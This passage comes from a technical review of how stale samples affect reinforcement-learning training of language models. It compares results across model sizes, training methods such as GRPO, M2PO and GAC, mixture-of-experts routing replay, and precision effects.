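$$\|\delta_t\| \;\le\; \big(L + \Gamma\sqrt{2C_\pi}\big)\,U \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1}\eta_j$$

With a constant learning rate, the sum is $k\eta$, so a lag of 20 has the same limit on its bias as a lag of 10 at twice the learning rate.

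Li, Zhou and Lan measured this kind of bias in their 0.6-billion-parameter model by comparing stale and fresh gradients. With a correction that did not reweight the samples, the bias grew almost exactly in proportion to the distance between the model weights, and after 40 updates it was 2.5 times as large as the random noise in the gradient. With capped importance weights, the bias remained within the noise.

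### Two laws of collapse

The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, and a large bias is not necessarily harmful. To explain collapse, Song and colleagues add a simplified model in which the bias tends to push the policy further in the direction it has already moved. The drift dies out if this feedback is weak, but continues from one synchronization to the next if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the noise in the gradients.

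The strength of the feedback depends on the average lag times the learning rate. This leads to the first law, that training becomes unstable at a roughly constant value of $S\eta$. Doubling the interval between synchronizations therefore roughly halves the learning rate at which training becomes unstable.

The second law applies to runs beyond that boundary. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales gradients so that step size depends mainly on how consistently they point the same way. Once the policy drifts in a consistent direction, the steps are about as large as they can get, so more lag doesn't speed up the drift. How far the policy drifts then depends only on the learning rate and the number of updates. If training collapses when the policy has drifted a certain distance, the number of updates before collapse is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The product of these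 two quantities is therefore a constant, called the collapse budget.

The explanation for these laws is less secure than the bound because it assumes that the drift keeps its direction and reaches full speed, and neither assumption was checked directly. But the experimental pattern is very regular. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using three synchronization intervals and four learning rates. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different mathematics dataset, at only one interval. The table shows the number of updates before collapse.

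| Learning rate | Llama 1B and 3B, S = 8 | Llama 1B and 3B, S = 16 | Llama 1B and 3B, S = 32 | Qwen3-8B, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 | stable |

The two Llama models had the same outcome as each other in each of the 12 settings. Both were stable when $S\eta$ was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Their collapse budget was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ throughout. Qwen3-8B also changed from stable to unstable between $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$, but its budget was twice as large, at $6.4\times10^{-5}$.

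An unstable run can improve for a long time before it fails, so the length of an experiment can affect which model looks more tolerant. At $S = 16$ and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, a comparison that ended after 200 updates would have shown both Llama models collapsing and Qwen3-8B still doing well, but Qwen3-8B failed 120 updates later. Early warning signs are of limited help. Song and colleagues found that the alignment of successive gradients, which some stabilization methods monitor, rose only shortly before collapse in runs near the boundary.

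The numerical thresholds do not hold in other training setups. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary clipping, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and 1,024 updates between synchronizations. Their value of $S\eta$ was about 320 times the lowest at which the Llama models collapsed, yet Qwen levelled off instead of collapsing. Their batches were an eighth as large and they used no KL penalty, but no experiment shows which of the many differences was responsible.

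### What the collapse experiments show about size

The grid of settings was too coarse for the matching Llama results to establish that size makes no difference. Each model's boundary could lie anywhere between $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$, so one model could tolerate nearly twice as much lag as the other and their columns in the table would still be identical.

Song and colleagues narrowed the range for the 3-billion-parameter model's boundary with extra runs at $S = 32$. The model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at an $S\eta$ of $2.56\times10^{-6}$, so its boundary lies between that value and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. They report no extra runs of this kind for the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger Llama could therefore tolerate anything from 20% less lag than the smaller one to twice as much.

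The collapse budgets are more informative. The experiments recorded collapse only at synchronizations, so each run gives an imprecise estimate, but combining runs with different synchronization intervals narrows the range. Under the study's simplest model, which assumes steady drift, both Llama models' budgets lie between $2.88\times10^{-5}$ and $3.20\times10^{-5}$, so they differ by at most about 11%. Tripling the number of parameters therefore seems to have had little effect on how long an unstable run lasted, which makes it less likely that size alone explains why Qwen3-8B took twice as long to collapse. Qwen3-8B also differs from the Llama models in family and training data, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

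Most settings used a single seed, but the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$ used three. At each of the four learning rates in the table, all three seeds collapsed at the same synchronization, so chance probably had little effect there. The study doesn't repeat this check for the other two models.

The bound doesn't show whether larger models should be more tolerant. Song and colleagues measure distance as a root-mean-square average over the weights, so the number of parameters does not appear in the bound, but they caution that the constants may still depend on it. $\Gamma$ and $L$ depend on the size of the gradients and on how sensitive they are to the importance ratios, either of which could change with scale. $C_\pi$ measures how much the model's output changes when its weights move by a given average amount. Larger models will tolerate more lag at the same learning rate if that sensitivity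 falls with size, and less if many small weight changes add up to a larger change in the output. The maximum step $U$ is less likely to vary with model size under AdamW, though the learning rate often does.

The strength of the feedback could also depend on how well the model performs the task. For an idealized form of GRPO with very large groups, Song and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards strengthens the drift on problems the model solves less than half the time and weakens it on those it solves more often. A larger model would then be more stable on a given dataset because it solves more of the problems, and would lose that advantage on a harder dataset. The effect may be weaker in practice, since the experiments used groups of eight responses and the effect disappears in groups of two or three. Li, Zhou and Lan measured the gap between stale and fresh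 gradients at 0.6 billion parameters. Repeating the measurement at several model sizes would show more directly whether the bias changes with scale.

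## Do larger models lose less from stale samples in reasoning RL?

Reasoning is a harder test of tolerance than the short summaries in the Pythia size sweep, because a model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Developers also usually train reasoning models with GRPO instead of online DPO. At least three studies have trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters on both fresh (or nearly fresh) and stale samples. With stale samples, the larger model lost slightly fewer points than the smaller one in one study and more than twice as many in the other two.

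### A lag of 16 updates

*GAC* is the study in which the larger model did better. It compares ordinary GRPO on fresh samples with GRPO on samples 16 updates old, using the same mathematics problems for every model. The scores are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Fresh samples | Lag of 16 | Points lost | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 6.0 | 15.4% |
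| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 7.4 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 5.8 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 3.5 | 14.1% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the percentage of the score lost falls steadily with size, but the number of points lost doesn't follow the same pattern. The smallest and largest models lost almost the same number of points, and their percentages differ mainly because the smallest model had a lower score to begin with. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters make a fairer comparison, since they did about equally well on fresh samples, and the larger of the two lost 1.6 fewer points.

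The table omits the scores before training, so it doesn't show what share of its gain each model kept. The 8-billion-parameter model kept a larger share than the 4-billion-parameter model only if its gain from fresh samples was at least 78% as large as the smaller model's. For example, if the smaller model scored 30% before training and the larger one scored above about 35%, the larger model kept a smaller share. It is quite possible that the larger model started that high.

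The average also combines opposite trends. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the loss shrank from 6.9 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 6.7 at 4 billion and 1.6 at 8 billion. On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, the loss grew from 3.7 points to 7.4 and then 9.5, and the percentage lost grew from 14% to 21%. One possible reason is that the largest model is more capable than most MATH500 problems require, so a small setback in training makes it miss few additional problems. A different choice of benchmarks could have reversed the conclusion about size.

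Song and colleagues found that stability depends on the lag multiplied by the learning rate. GAC used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every model, so smaller steps for larger models can't explain the result. Chance might explain it, because the table gives one score per setting and the losses of the three Qwen3 models differ by only 1.6 points. In Pan's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three stable runs with capped importance ratios and different orders of training data had final scores up to 4.5 points apart. Those scores came from a single benchmark. Averaging over seven benchmarks removes some of the noise in testing, but not the differences between training runs.

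GAC also gives collapse times for Qwen3-1.7B on a different set of problems. Training collapsed after about 220 steps at a lag of 8, 150 at a lag of 16 and 130 at a lag of 32. Collapse times for the larger models would allow a comparison that does not depend on their starting scores.

### A lag of 256 updates

A lag of 16 may be mild for some uses. When a model works as a software agent, attempting a task once and testing the code can take two hours, while an update can take a minute. The model may then be updated 120 times before the first result comes back. With such tasks in mind, Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained six models on samples at least 256 updates old in *Prosperity Before Collapse* (2026).

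They stored each response when the policy generated it and used it once, 256 updates later. For the first 256 updates, all the samples came from the starting model. They updated the policy four times on each batch, so the "fresh" runs had a lag of 0 to 3 updates and the stale runs had a lag of 256 to 259. Every run lasted about 4,000 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The last column of the table gives the results for M2PO, their modification of GRPO for stale samples.

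| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag of 256 | Points lost | Percentage lost | M2PO, lag of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 2.6 | 7.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 10.6 | 20.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 6.9 | 12.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 2.7 | 10.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 3.6 | 7.3% | 48.8% |
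| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 4.6 | 8.9% | 52.6% |

With ordinary GRPO, the loss from stale samples shows no steady trend with model size. It rises between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then falls at 8 and 32 billion. GSPO, which clips the ratio for a whole response instead of each token, also lost more at 4 billion parameters (7.5 points) than at 1.7 billion (2.9 points).

The 32-billion-parameter model is the largest in the comparison, but no other model is similar enough to isolate the effect of size. The other Qwen2.5 model specializes in mathematics and can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, a quarter of the other models' limit. The mathematics model still lost slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model, both in points and as a percentage.

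The starting scores are missing here too. Qwen3-Base-8B would have to have gained 2.7 times as much from fresh samples as Qwen3-Base-1.7B to have kept the same share of its gain. That is possible, since it finished 20 points higher, but these results don't support the claim that the larger model was more tolerant. Neither do those of Tian and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points at an average lag of about 512 while Qwen3-1.7B lost 4.0.

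Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks. This hides any decline later in the run and slightly inflates every score.

It is not safe to conclude from the two studies together that size helps at a lag of 16 but not at 256, because Llama-3.2-3B, which appears in both, did not lose more at the longer lag. On the seven benchmarks that the studies share, it lost 3.5 points at a lag of 16 in GAC and 3.0 at a lag of 256 in the other study. GAC used a KL penalty and the other study did not. That difference or the choice of checkpoint could have affected the losses.

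### Does a better training method remove the effect of size?

Zheng, Zhao and Chen blame much of the loss on clipping. When they removed it, training started fast and later collapsed, as Tian and colleagues had seen with looser clipping. In 90 million tokens from a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that the tokens with ratios furthest from 1 tended to be those where the model had been most uncertain what to write next. Many were words that start or redirect a line of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", so clipping removed some of the most useful parts of the update.

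M2PO replaces the fixed limit on each token with one on the whole batch. It calculates the squared logarithm of each token's importance ratio, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the ratio moves away from 1. If the batch average is above 0.04, M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until the average falls below that level. Like PPO, it drops only tokens whose ratio has already moved in the direction the update would push it.

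Suppose 97 of 100 such tokens have a ratio of 1.1 and three have a ratio of 3. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, PPO would clip all three when the advantage is positive. Under M2PO, the average squared log ratio starts at 0.045. Dropping one of the three lowers it to 0.033, which is low enough for the other two to still contribute.

With this change, training on stale samples matched or beat GRPO on fresh samples for five of the six models and fell half a point short for the sixth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The remaining differences have no clear relation to size. These results suggest that developers can avoid most of the damage from stale samples at 1.7 billion parameters as well as at 32 billion.

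In the stale GRPO runs, an average of 0.66% of tokens were outside the clipping limits for Qwen3-Base-1.7B and 1.22% for Qwen2.5-32B. With fresh samples, the rates were 0.07% and 0.05%. The larger model's rate with stale samples was almost twice the smaller model's, although the two come from different families. It should have been lower if larger models tolerate stale samples because their probabilities change less during training.

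*GAC*, like the variance control of Huang, Zhang and colleagues, restrains training when a warning sign appears. The sign it uses is alignment between successive gradients, which in stale runs tend to point the same way and push the policy too far. The method shrinks the part of the new gradient that repeats the previous one if alignment is moderate, and skips the update if it is very strong. At a lag of 16, larger models had little room to improve on smaller ones, because GAC finished within 0.5 points of fresh GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.4 at 4 billion and 0.1 at 8 billion.

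Neither study isolates the effect of staleness on its new method, because neither compares M2PO or GAC on stale samples with the same method on fresh ones. Both accuracy tables instead use ordinary GRPO on fresh samples as the baseline. The problem is clearest for Qwen3-Base-1.7B, which scored 3.6 points higher with M2PO on stale samples than with GRPO on fresh ones. Old samples are unlikely to be better than new ones, so M2PO is probably a better method than GRPO for this model at any lag. M2PO might have scored even higher on fresh samples, in which case staleness did lower its score.

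M2PO was also less successful in GAC's experiments. At a lag of only 16, it finished 5.3 points below fresh GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters, 4.7 at 4 billion and 4.0 at 8 billion. The loss shrinks with size, but the 1.3-point difference between the smallest and largest models could easily be chance. A correction may not work as well in a new setup as it did in the study that introduced it.

### Two models of similar size

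Models of about the same size can also differ in how well they tolerate stale samples. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as search agents, which answer a question by querying a search tool over several turns. They kept the number of questions per update at 16 and increased the number per batch from 32 to 512. This raised the number of updates on each batch from 2 to 32, and the average lag from 0.5 to 15.5 updates.

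The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over five sets of questions. The four methods are versions of GRPO that differ in how they give credit for each search.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, lag 0.5 | Qwen3-8B, lag 1.5 | Qwen3-8B, lag 15.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, lag 0.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, lag 1.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, lag 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 39.5 |
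| GiGPO | 47.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 38.3 | 39.7 |

From the shortest lag to the longest, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 6.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.0. Zhao and colleagues concluded that Qwen3-8B was more sensitive to off-policy data. A difference of one billion parameters is unlikely to explain this gap, so the model family may matter more than size.

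However, the contrast depends heavily on the lag from which losses are measured. With three of the four methods, Qwen2.5-7B did better at a lag of 1.5 than at 0.5, which suggests that some of its scores at the shortest lag were unusually low. Measured from a lag of 1.5, Qwen3-8B lost 4.3 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.2, though Qwen2.5-7B lost more than Qwen3-8B with Search-R1, the simplest method.

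Qwen3-8B also wrote its search requests in a format it had learned in earlier training, whereas Qwen2.5-7B used an unfamiliar one. At the shortest lag, Search-R1 scored 5.6 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B in the familiar format, so format alone can matter as much as a large increase in lag. Model family could plausibly explain the difference in tolerance, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of format.

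### A run with 32 billion parameters

*RLAX* reports one of the larger tests of staleness on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. It compares two limits on sample age when training QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on competitive programming problems. Raising the limit from 16 to 32 updates hardly changed the gain in reward per step and cut the average step time from 75 seconds to 45.

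This is encouraging for developers of large models, but it is little evidence about the effect of model size. The comparison has no run with fresh samples, so both limits might have caused the same loss. The limits are also maximums, and the trainer used newer samples whenever it could, so the typical lag may have been much lower and may not have doubled when the limit did. The only smaller model mentioned is the 3-billion-parameter one trained on 10 samples, which is no basis for a comparison. According to RLAX, the effect of staleness depends on the workload, and each full experiment needs a trial run first.

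### Stale samples are often harder problems

In GAC and the M2PO study, the researchers set the same lag for easy and hard problems. When generation and training run in parallel, the lag depends on how long each response takes to generate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DORA* that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in their own production system. The policy may go through several updates before one of these long responses is finished. Hard problems tend to need long responses, so the stalest samples in a batch often come from the hardest problems.

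Comparing old and new samples from the same run is therefore a misleading way to judge the effect of staleness. For example, a small model might solve 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, whether or not its samples are stale. If 80% of the fresh samples but only 20% of the stale ones come from easy problems, the model will get 78% of the fresh samples and 42% of the stale ones right. A larger model that solves 70% of the hard problems but is otherwise the same will get 86% and 74% right. The gap shrinks from 36 points to 12, so the larger model looks far more tolerant, although staleness has harmed neither model. Comparing old and new responses to problems of equal difficulty would avoid this error.

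Li, Ling and colleagues warn that discarding samples that are too old may remove harder problems more often than easy ones. Two models with the same age limit could then train on different mixtures of problems, especially if one writes longer responses. Hu and colleagues avoid discarding long responses by running several versions of the policy at once. The version that starts a response also finishes it, while the newest version starts on new problems.

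### Mistakes in the setup

Small errors in an experiment can have effects as large as the differences between models. Pan compared two ways of training on stale samples, one that corrects for staleness with capped importance ratios and one, called SAN, that doesn't use the sampler's probabilities. When the sampler received new weights every 64 updates, all nine runs with versions of SAN beat all six baseline runs. This result isn't conclusive, because three of the baseline runs used GRPO with no working correction, and the three with capped ratios all used the same order of training data.

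The second flaw came from a launch script that overwrote one of its own settings. The runs were labeled with three different data orders, and random sampling made their results differ slightly, so nothing looked wrong. After Pan fixed the script, SAN's average lead over capped ratios fell to 0.9 points, and capped ratios did better on one of the three data orders. In a single pair of runs with twice the learning rate and a longer interval between new weights, capped ratios reached 83.7% and a version of SAN reached 73.3%.

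A size sweep can have the same kind of error. Larger models need more processors and often different settings for dividing the work among them, so a mistake may affect only one size. Pan recommends checking the settings that each run actually used and comparing runs in pairs with the same data order. Researchers could do the same when comparing model sizes, using several data orders for each size.

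Pan also found that a common setting in the training library verl can leave GRPO's clipping inactive. This may affect the results in *GAC*, whose experiments ran on verl. *GAC*'s list of settings doesn't specify which probabilities the trainer used for the importance ratio. If the trainer recomputed them just before a single update on each batch, clipping was inactive and the losses in the *GAC* table are those of uncorrected GRPO. The M2PO study also used verl, but its GRPO runs clipped far more tokens at a lag of 256 than with fresh samples, so clipping was active.

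## Does the pattern hold in mixture-of-experts models and very large runs?

The size comparisons so far used dense models, but many of the largest language models use a mixture of experts. In each expert layer, a small network called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. According to *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these models typically use less than 10% of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token.

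A trend found in dense models may not hold in mixture-of-experts models, partly because their size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. Adding experts increases only the total. The router also either selects an expert or leaves it out, which creates a kind of mismatch that dense models don't have. Most of the evidence on this comes from a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It shows how routing makes stale samples more harmful, but not whether larger mixture-of-experts models tolerate them better.

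### A small change can switch experts

Suppose a router picks two experts for each token and gives experts A, B and C scores of 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. An update that raises C's score by 0.02 replaces B with C, so the token passes through different weights. The changed output can cause further switches in later layers. Researchers call these changes router drift, and *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that about 10% of the experts chosen for a token change after policy updates.

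Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team included the choice of experts in the importance ratio. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the training software's version of the policy at the weights that wrote the sample. The experts chosen by $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the behaviour policy $\mu$ are $e$, $e^{\text{old}}$ and $e^{\mu}$. Leaving out the prompt and the earlier text, the ratio for token $y_t$ is

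$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid e)}{\mu(y_t \mid e^{\mu})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\text{old}})}{\mu(y_t \mid e^{\mu})} \times \frac{\pi(y_t \mid e)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e^{\text{old}})}$$

The first factor compares the training and generating software at the same weights, and the second compares new weights with old ones. The selected experts can differ in either comparison, so the ratio can jump even when the weights have barely changed. If a token has a probability of 0.30 with expert B and 0.15 with expert C, switching from B to C halves its ratio.

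Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with two updates per batch, an average lag of only half an update. GRPO still lowered its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.2% to 71.5%. GSPO, which uses a single importance ratio for the whole response, raised it to 76.4%, and their own method, which gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted, raised it to 77.1%. They didn't run GRPO on fresh samples, so the drop under GRPO may not be due to staleness alone.

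### Routing replay

Routing replay removes the switches by making the trainer use the same experts as before. It works as follows:

1. While the model writes a response, the software records which experts each layer chose for each token.
2. The trainer receives these choices along with the text.
3. When the trainer recalculates a token's probability, it uses the recorded experts, even if the current router would choose others.
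4. The current router still decides how much weight each recorded expert gets, so training can continue to change the router.

This version is called rollout routing replay, or R3. An older version, R2, replays the experts that the training software would have chosen at the old weights. R2 therefore removes switches caused by staleness, while R3 also removes those caused by differences between the two programs. Neither makes the two calculations identical because, as *Stale but Stable* points out, the inputs to each layer and the experts' weights may still differ.

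Zheng and colleagues tested both versions of replay, R2 and R3, on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using 4,096 mathematics problems. They made one, two, four or eight updates on each batch, which gives average lags of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 updates. With one update, plain importance weighting was the most stable method and replay brought no gain. With two and four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either replay or clipping. R2 did better than R3 at two updates, but at four and eight R3 did better and R2 could not keep training stable.

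The paper suggests that this reversal reflects a trade-off. Replay keeps the ratios steadier, but it trains a slightly different policy from the one that will generate the next responses. R2 avoids this bias in the first update on each batch, because the old and current weights are then the same, but R3 does not. The bias outweighs the benefit of steadier ratios when the data is nearly fresh, but not when it is stale.

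These lags are much smaller than the average lag of 31.5 that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model tolerated on summaries. But the tests differ in much more than architecture. The Qwen responses could be 256 times as long, and Zheng and colleagues generated them at 8-bit precision as a stress test. After they stabilized training, the on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores, so the staleness did no lasting harm at this size.

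Replay has also helped with one update per batch. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which introduced R3, reports that GRPO collapsed at step 100 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with about 16 billion parameters, but stayed stable for all 250 steps with R3. Zheng and colleagues attribute such differences between these results and their own to the earlier study's shorter runs and more precise generation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes replay as crucial for stable training and reports that DeepSeek has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters.

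### Does replay train the wrong experts?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Router Drift Control* that replay sends the gradient to the wrong experts. Suppose the model used experts A and B for a token when it wrote the response, but the current router would choose A and C. Replay still uses A and B, so the token helps to train B and contributes nothing directly to C, even though the current policy would rely on C. The gradient therefore differs from the one the current routing would give.

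Dong and colleagues make a similar criticism and show that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the gap between the recorded and current routing. Their method keeps replay but adds to each router a small predictor, trained to predict how the router will change. The model then generates its responses using the experts that the router is likely to select after the next updates. On a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 40.3% with this method and 28.0% with ordinary replay.

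Jin and colleagues drop replay and discard the responses whose routing has changed most. For each layer, they calculate the share of a response's routing choices that went to each expert, once for the generating software and once for the current trainer. If the shares of three experts change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance between the two sets of shares is 0.1. They average this distance over all layers and, among responses of similar length, remove the 8% with the highest averages. They train on the rest with the current router's own choices. The average can miss some drift, because the shares stay the same when two tokens swap experts.

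Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on batches of 2,048 responses, with either one or 16 updates per batch, for an average lag of 0 or 7.5 updates. The table averages the best scores on two years of a mathematics competition.

| Method | 1 update | 16 updates | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.5% | 46.7% | 24.8 |
| GRPO with R3 | 70.2% | 54.9% | 15.3 |
| GRPO with capped ratios | 75.7% | 66.8% | 8.9 |
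| GRPO with capped ratios and filtering | 75.5% | 72.1% | 3.4 |

The bottom two rows give the fairest test of filtering, which made almost no difference with one update per batch but added about 5 points with 16. The results are less useful for judging replay because Jin and colleagues, unlike Zheng and colleagues, did not combine it with capped ratios. The losses also reflect more than staleness, since the runs with 16 updates per batch used smaller, noisier updates and made 16 times as many of them for the same number of responses.

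### Different probabilities from identical weights

The first factor in the ratio reflects training-inference mismatch, the gap between the probabilities that the generating and training programs assign to the same token. It arises because the programs use different numerical precision and add numbers in different orders. The gap stays small in a dense model but can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, where a rounding difference can change the choice of expert.

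Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mismatch in log-odds, the logarithm of a token's probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If the trainer gives the token a probability of $p$ and its log-odds exceed the generating software's by $\varepsilon$, the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

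A gap of $\varepsilon = 2$ gives a ratio of 4.2 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 1.06 when $p$ is 0.99. The same gap therefore matters much more for tokens the model is unsure about.

In the dense comparison model, $\varepsilon$ stayed close to zero. In mixture-of-experts models most values were also small, but a few were very large, and these extremes grew as the two programs selected different experts in more layers. In one such model after reinforcement learning, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Weighting tokens by their exact ratios would therefore cause the same loss of effective sample size as stale data, and a size sweep on dense models would hardly show this loss.

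A method that handles this mismatch may fail on stale samples. Li, Zhou and Lan tested one that subtracts the expected gradient under the sampler at each point in the text. In their Countdown experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model, on-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. The method matched this score when the sampler ran at 8-bit precision, but reached only 12.2% when the sampler never received new weights. Adding capped importance weights raised the score with stale samples to 32.0%.

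Attention can also involve all-or-nothing choices, as routing does. GLM-5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, selects 2,048 earlier tokens for its attention layers to consider. According to *GLM-5* (2026), performance fell drastically within a few training steps when the software could make different selections from the same input. A slightly slower method that always selects the same tokens for a given input fixed the problem.

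### Rounding can leave the sampler behind

Low precision can also create a lag that the usual checks miss. The trainer stores its weights at 32-bit precision, but the sampler usually receives a copy rounded to bf16, a 16-bit format. Near a weight of $w$, bf16 values are about $|w|/128$ apart, so the copy doesn't change until the weight has moved roughly half that distance. For example, a weight of 1/64 has to move by about 0.00006, which takes about 60 updates of one millionth each in the same direction.

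Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the sampler's weights changed with each update when they trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The sampler's policy was 50 to 150 updates behind the trainer's stored weights. The importance ratio didn't reveal this lag, because the trainer also calculates its probabilities from rounded weights. In a test on 64 logic puzzles, one update raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the sampler used full precision. With the usual rounding, accuracy was still 19% after three updates.

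The gap widens at lower learning rates, because fewer updates are large enough to change the rounded copy. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so a large model's hidden lag might be large even when its recorded lag is small. Gao and Gao tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

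Their fix rounds each weight up or down at random, so the copy is right on average, and trains on that same copy. On a logic task, the fix raised accuracy by 10.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.7 at 1.7 billion and 0.4 at 4 billion. These results seem to show larger models tolerating the hidden lag better, but the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 98.8% without the fix and had almost no room to improve. Each size also had only one run per method. On the mixture-of-experts model, the difference between training with and without the fix was within the noise.

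Removing the lag doesn't always help. On one task, Qwen3-1.7B with the fix learned to answer without reasoning and scored 52.3%, compared with 66.8% under ordinary rounding. Deliberately adding lag, by giving the sampler a running average of recent weights, raised the score to about 71%.

### What lags do very large runs use?

*LlamaRL* (2025) describes a system that Meta used to train dense Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Generation and training run in parallel with a lag of one or more updates. To keep training stable, the developers capped each token's importance ratio at a constant, and found that values between 2 and 10 generally worked well. Without this correction, training on more complex mixtures of data was sometimes unstable at 70 billion parameters as well as at 8 billion.

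Meta compared the quality of parallel and on-policy training only at 8 billion parameters, where the results were similar. The 70-billion-parameter model improved too little on the chosen mathematics data for a useful comparison. At 405 billion parameters, the published test measured speed, and the time per step fell from 636 seconds to 60. The experiments show that very large models can be trained with some lag, but not that they tolerate it better than small ones.

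GLM-5's training on long coding and search tasks used several safeguards against off-policy data. The sampler received new weights after a fixed number of updates, and the trainer then reset its optimizer. The trainer discarded a response if the oldest model version that generated any part of it was too far behind the current one. It also ignored any token whose importance ratio fell outside a set range around 1. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule applies whether the update would raise or lower the ratio.

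Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. Its developers apply the same limit on token ratios but try to save long responses that are partly out of date. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which version of the model wrote each token. The system keeps a response if a large enough share of its tokens is recent, and trains only on the recent tokens. If the first 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token response are too old, for example, the other 8,000 may still be usable.

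This saves computation but doesn't make the remaining text on-policy. The recent tokens still follow a stale opening, and such tokens caused much of the damage in Tian and colleagues' runs. Solar's developers also sample across response lengths in every batch, because short responses finish first and would otherwise dominate the start of training. Hu and colleagues' findings on response length suggest that a comparison of model sizes would need a similar control.

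## Does size close the gap between offline and online preference training?

Offline preference training uses fixed pairs of responses, so its staleness never ends, whereas in the parallel systems described so far it ends whenever the sampler receives new weights. The main test of whether this harms larger policies less is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, May 2024). They trained policies from Google's T5X family with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, both online and offline.

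### The same preferences, online and offline

As in the study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, a gold model relabelled the training pairs. This one was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which compares two responses and estimates which is better. The pairs came from four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model first trained on the same pairs, then evaluated new responses from the policy.

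In most reinforcement learning, an online learner collects true rewards that an offline learner doesn't get. Here, the online learner's only feedback comes from a proxy trained on the offline learner's data, so it wasn't obvious that online training would do better.

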